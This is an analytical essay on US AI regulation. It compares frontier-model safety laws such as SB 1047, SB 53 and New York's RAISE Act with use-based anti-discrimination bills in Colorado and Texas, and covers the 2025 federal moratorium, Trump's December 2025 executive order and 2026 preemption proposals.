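New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mowshowitz strongly supported it and argued that it would cost a few large companies very little, since most of them already did much of what it required. But he considered it insufficient on its own and noted that the fines would not rise with the damage, even if an incident cost billions.

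Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly all of the text with wording from SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Legislative leaders won some concessions before she signed the act on December 19 (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The agreed changes removed the ban on risky releases. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Subsequent amendments limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*).

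| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
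| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | Took effect January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act still require published plans, which Mowshowitz saw as SB 1047's main addition to existing law. But the threat of punishment is far weaker, because a $1 million fine is only 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

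None of these laws fully follows from his argument. If the danger arises when a developer creates a model, rules that apply at release may come too late, because someone could steal the model or it could escape before then. The RAISE Act he supported required developers to have a safety plan before releasing a model outside the company. SB 53 does better because its frameworks cover unreleased weights and internal use.

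An early draft of SB 1047 went furthest, barring developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This rule fits Mowshowitz's argument best, but it is one of the hardest to apply because developers can test a model only after training it. Alexander supported the bill but thought this clause made less sense than the rest for that reason. The final version restricted use and release instead.

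In *Pick Your Poison*, a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he discussed why modest prudence may not be enough and why the world may need to control the pace of frontier AI development.

### Discrimination as an aim in its own right

Colorado's legislators wrote their act to prevent discrimination, so leaving catastrophic risks alone would not make it a failure by its own standard. SB 1047 likewise would not have helped a job applicant whom a cheap scoring tool rejected because of age. Mowshowitz's argument is a good reply to Newsom, who offered use-based rules as a better way to protect the public from AI's dangers, but a much weaker one to someone who wants fair hiring.

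Civil rights and digital rights groups want the law to impose duties on companies before harm occurs, because lawsuits depend on victims noticing the harm, and rejected applicants seldom can. The companies hold the evidence and may prefer not to look for bias unless the law requires it.

Opponents reply that discrimination is already illegal, whether a person or a program does it, and that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to test their tools. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, gives this view some support. Derek Mobley, a job seeker over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. The court let central parts of the case proceed in 2024, and in 2025 it allowed other older applicants to join the age claim. Existing law can apply to vendors as well as employers. But Mobley said he had applied for more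 than 100 jobs without success, and the case took over two years to reach that stage. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, which leaves more of it to states and private plaintiffs.

Mowshowitz has answered the civil rights case only briefly, in remarks about harms that society can correct as they appear and about the reach of disparate-impact lawsuits. Neither point explains how an applicant would discover the harm.

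He also does not rely on existing law alone to deal with catastrophes. He supported SB 1047 even though negligent developers were already liable, because he wanted outsiders to see their safety plans before a disaster. Civil rights groups make much the same argument for impact assessments, although companies would not have had to publish the assessments.

The best reason to put lighter duties on hiring software than on frontier models is that a court can compensate a rejected applicant or order the employer to reconsider, but it can't undo a catastrophe. This doesn't justify exempting hiring software entirely. Courts can correct only the errors that come to light, so applicants would still need notices and explanations.

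Garicano wanted free individuals in the market to bear AI's benefits and losses. Mowshowitz replied that this was only half right, because catastrophes and many other harms also fall on people who never accepted the risk. That reasoning also applies to hiring, on a much smaller scale, since a job applicant usually has no say in whether an employer uses scoring software.

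## How opponents of regulation treated the two kinds of bill as one

Mowshowitz supports laws for frontier developers and objects to laws like Colorado's, but many opponents of AI regulation treated the two alike. Some blamed both kinds of bill on people who fear an AI catastrophe, or criticized both kinds in the same terms. In 2025 they nearly persuaded Congress to block both at once.

### Who was behind the Texas draft

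In *AI #88*, Mowshowitz wrote that the Texas draft had "nothing whatsoever to do" with people worried about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. He said the same of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. He did not name anyone who had blamed them for the draft.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, placed such blame on Anthropic a year later. In October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Anthropic warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it had endorsed SB 53 the month before. But Sacks did not distinguish frontier-model bills from the many state bills on other subjects, and his post gave no evidence that Anthropic was behind laws like Colorado's.

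Mowshowitz believed the Texas draft came from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a January 2025 essay in *Hyperdimensional*, Ball traced the bill to a working group of policymakers from several states that the Forum had convened. He called the Forum a "progressive non-profit" that wants to import European technology law, whereas Mowshowitz emphasized its corporate members. The Forum has presented itself as the neutral convener of a bipartisan group, not as the author of bills by the group's members.

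These accounts are compatible. A shared working group would help explain why the Texas and Colorado bills have some definitions in common, but it does not show that the Forum or its corporate members wrote them. A membership list is weak evidence of authorship, and it would link Anthropic to the Texas bill as easily as it links Google.

Mowshowitz's denial is better supported than his theory about the bill's origin. Ball had opposed SB 1047 and had no reason to protect its supporters, yet he doesn't mention them in his account either. The draft was also mainly about discrimination, and it contained almost nothing that someone worried about human extinction would have asked for.

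### Ng and Ball on the Texas bill and SB 1047

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain and the education company Coursera, wrote in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2025 that the first Texas bill contained many of SB 1047's problems. He thought it would have placed unreasonable requirements on companies that provide models, without making people safer.

SB 1047 and the Texas bill both required developers to take reasonable care and document their precautions. But one of Ng's main objections to SB 1047 in 2024 was that it regulated a general-purpose technology, when safety depends on how people apply it. That objection doesn't apply to the Texas bill, which regulated applications.

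Ball also opposed both bills, but he compared their provisions. His essay was about HB 1709, the version that Capriglione filed in December 2024, which Ball considered much more aggressive than SB 1047:

| | SB 1047 | HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable care | Reasonable care |
| Who owed it | Developers of models that cost over $100 million | Developers, distributors such as cloud companies, and all but small businesses that use AI |
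| Harm to avoid | Catastrophes, including damage above $500 million | Algorithmic discrimination |
| Regulator's powers | Narrow rulemaking | Binding standards for "ethical" AI |

To show how far HB 1709 reached, Ball imagined an employer using seven AI tools to fill one job. The tools write the job description, place advertisements, block bots, filter applicants, schedule interviews, read résumés and set the salary. Ball thought each would need its own impact assessment, and he put the possible fines at $350,000 (one $50,000 violation per tool) to $1.4 million (which matches two $100,000 violations per tool). SB 1047 would have required nothing of this employer.

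Ball probably overstated the number of assessments. He reached seven by treating each small step as a separate decision. Under HB 1709, an AI output counted only if it was likely to change a decision and weighed more than any other factor. A filter that rejects applicants could easily meet that test, but a scheduling tool would rarely be the main reason someone gets or loses a job.

Mowshowitz concluded that the bill was in many ways "a caricature of what some opponents of SB 1047 claimed that bill would do." He had made a similar point in October, writing that by the logic of SB 1047's opponents, the Texas bill would cripple the AI industry.

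### Whether the veto cleared the way for worse bills

Mowshowitz blamed the Texas draft partly on the people who had persuaded Newsom to veto SB 1047. He had predicted that those celebrating the veto would "rue the day", and when the Texas draft appeared 29 days later, he wrote that he hadn't expected it so soon. In *AI #91: Deep Thinking* (2024), he argued that SB 1047 could have become a model for other states and that its defeat left room for use-based bills. Ball disagreed because he believed that passing good regulations does not prevent bad ones.

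Newsom's veto message lends some support to Mowshowitz's argument. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for ignoring whether companies use a system in high-risk settings, to make critical decisions or with sensitive data. A legislator could reasonably have taken this as encouragement to write a bill like Colorado's.

The timing weakens his argument, however. The veto could have helped these ideas spread, but it did not produce them. Polis signed the Colorado act more than four months before the veto. Connecticut's Senate had passed a similar bill in April 2024, and Capriglione had spent nearly a year collecting comments before he released his draft.

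Use-based bills also did badly after the veto. Virginia's legislature passed one in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas dropped its high-risk category, and Colorado replaced its act before it took effect. California adopted rules on automated hiring decisions in 2025, but the agency responsible had started work on them years earlier. California and New York also enacted frontier-model laws, though both were weaker than SB 1047.

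His theory also assumes that legislators see the two kinds of bill as substitutes. Some may, if they mainly want to show voters they are doing something about AI. But a frontier-model law gives civil rights groups nothing they want from a hiring law, so those groups would have kept asking for a hiring law even if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the bill covered laws specifically targeting "AI models, AI systems, or automated decision systems". These would have included both a safety-plan requirement for frontier developers and Colorado's rules on hiring software.

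Supporters of the moratorium wanted to prevent conflicting rules and give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Ng was disappointed when the moratorium failed, because he thought legislators would write better rules once they understood more about AI.

Some arguments for the moratorium began with the faults of use-based laws. An essay published by AEI, a free-market think tank, mocked the phrase "substantial factor in making a consequential decision" as unclear, then welcomed a moratorium on all state AI regulation. Thierer warned in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that more than 1,000 pending measures could create "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks".

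Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, checked the figure of roughly 1,000 bills, and Mowshowitz reported the results in *AI #123: Moratorium Moratorium* (2025). Adler found that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and about 90% of the rest imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves roughly 60. Adler thought at most about 40 bills a year mattered for frontier development. Since about 80% of state bills fail, about eight of those would become law.

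Mowshowitz added that even one law can matter a lot. Adler's estimate is also a poor measure of the burden on companies that use AI, because he counted requirements on developers. An employer could face a costly hiring law that isn't one of the eight.

The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Republican leaders arranged the nearly unanimous vote once they knew they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025), Mowshowitz noted that the decisive opponents were Republicans worried about big technology companies, children, privacy and copyright, and that hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk.

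Mowshowitz called the moratorium "insane", arguing that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI if it would not regulate AI itself. He also saw no need to act in advance, since the moratorium would have blocked existing laws as well as new ones. Congress could just as well wait until a state law caused trouble and override it then, or override one type of regulation at a time, whenever a federal replacement was ready.

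This would let Congress remove Colorado's rules and leave California's in place. But companies have to spend money preparing for a state law before it takes effect, and they can't recover it if Congress later overrides the law. Congress may also take years to act.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

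Trump justified the order by arguing that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, that some states require "ideological bias" in AI models, and that some laws reach beyond state borders (Federal Register, 2025). The only example he named was Colorado's law, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The Colorado act did not require false results, though a company might have altered accurate predictions to reduce a disparity. The complaint about false results doesn't apply to frontier-model laws. A developer can publish a safety plan under SB 53 without changing any of its model's answers.

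The order's remedies cover much more than its example. Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department had to list the most onerous laws, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. In *Showdown* (2025), the law firm Cooley expected uncertainty for both California and Colorado.

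Other parts of the order apply more to one kind of law than the other. Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require altering truthful AI outputs. LawAI, a legal research institute, presumes that this part is aimed at Colorado's act and similar laws. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, which would be more likely to displace laws like SB 53.

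Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI, but the order made no explicit exception for laws on catastrophic risks.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to expect states to keep enforcing theirs. But the administration used the order to put pressure on both kinds of regulation. In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. Compact's *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States* complained that the first major target was not Colorado or another Democratic state. Two months after opposing the Utah bill, the administration turned to Colorado, where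 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state.

Supporters of regulation sometimes grouped the laws together too. After Trump signed the order, the Colorado act's sponsor, Rodriguez, cited SB 53 as another law that states had passed because Washington had failed to act, according to Colorado Politics (2025).

### His terms for preemption

On March 20, 2026, the White House released an outline for the federal law that Trump had requested (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). The law would bar states from regulating AI development and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without AI. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

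Mowshowitz opposed the outline in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* (2026), arguing that it was mainly meant to get rid of SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them. But he wrote that he might accept a well-written version that exempted state laws on frontier risks. Such a version could still override laws like Colorado's.

He had taken a similar position in *AI #91*, when Ball proposed preempting both SB 1047-style bills and laws like Colorado's. Mowshowitz replied that he would "love" preemption from a Congress that also passed laws to "take care of the problem". He would therefore accept preemption of use-based state laws if Congress either left state frontier-model laws alone or replaced them with adequate federal ones.

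He wanted the March outline to restrict states more in one respect, because he worried that they could still use occupational licensing to keep AI from doing work such as giving medical advice. But he also recognized that some activities are harmless only while they are rare or expensive, so a state may have good reason to treat them differently once AI makes them cheap.

His terms offer little to a job applicant rejected by software. General discrimination laws would survive, but a state's special requirements for notices and explanations might not. Mowshowitz himself warned that the outline would leave courts applying old laws that legislators had not designed for AI.

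Later federal proposals offered more in return for preemption:

| Proposal | State use-based laws | State frontier-model laws | New federal duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | None |
| White House outline, March 2026 | Blocked if they unduly burden lawful uses | Blocked | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Left in force | Blocked for three years | Transparency and incident reporting |
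| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | Overridden | Duty of care; government can block unsafe models |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft separates the two kinds of law, but in the opposite way from Mowshowitz. It would suspend only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI and leave laws on its use intact, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 53 would therefore be at risk, while Colorado's law would survive.

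Whether the June draft meets his terms depends on how good the federal replacement is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections and independent verification organizations among the draft's provisions, along with the duties in the table. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall.

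The September draft fits a warning Mowshowitz gave in *AI #123*. He told opponents of SB 1047 that they would not get "a better debate later" and would like the one in 2026 even less. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. SB 1047 also included a duty of care, but it did not require government approval to release a model.

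This prediction has held up better than the one about use-based bills, but the SB 1047 veto may have had little to do with that. Bullock traces the change in Washington to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Senate draft would also end many state AI laws, a gain for opponents of state regulation that SB 1047 could not have offered.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

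The opponents' best reply is that a company must comply with every law that applies to it, whatever the law's purpose. Fifty reasonable laws can still conflict, and companies need lawyers to interpret each one. One large state can also set the rules for the whole country, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for California. This last problem is worse with frontier-model laws than with hiring laws, since an employer can more easily change its hiring process in one state.

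Use-based laws are still likely to cost much more in total, because they cover so many more companies. If each company had to comply with five state laws, ten frontier developers would have 50 sets of compliance work between them, and 100,000 employers would have 500,000.

Frontier-model laws have also been easier to comply with together than hiring laws so far. For example, a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents will usually meet California's too. Hiring laws can differ over which software they cover, what a notice must contain and who gets an appeal, so following the strictest one may not satisfy the others.

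Opponents can also point out that SB 1047 and the Colorado act both relied on "reasonable care", which leaves a company unsure what it must do until a court decides. This objection is stronger against SB 1047, because courts have decided employment discrimination cases for decades but have almost no experience judging what precautions a developer should take against an AI-assisted biological attack. The objection doesn't apply to SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, which contain no general duty of care.

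The burden of differing state laws is a good reason to have one federal law, but a weaker reason for the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws on frontier models without replacing them with federal rules.
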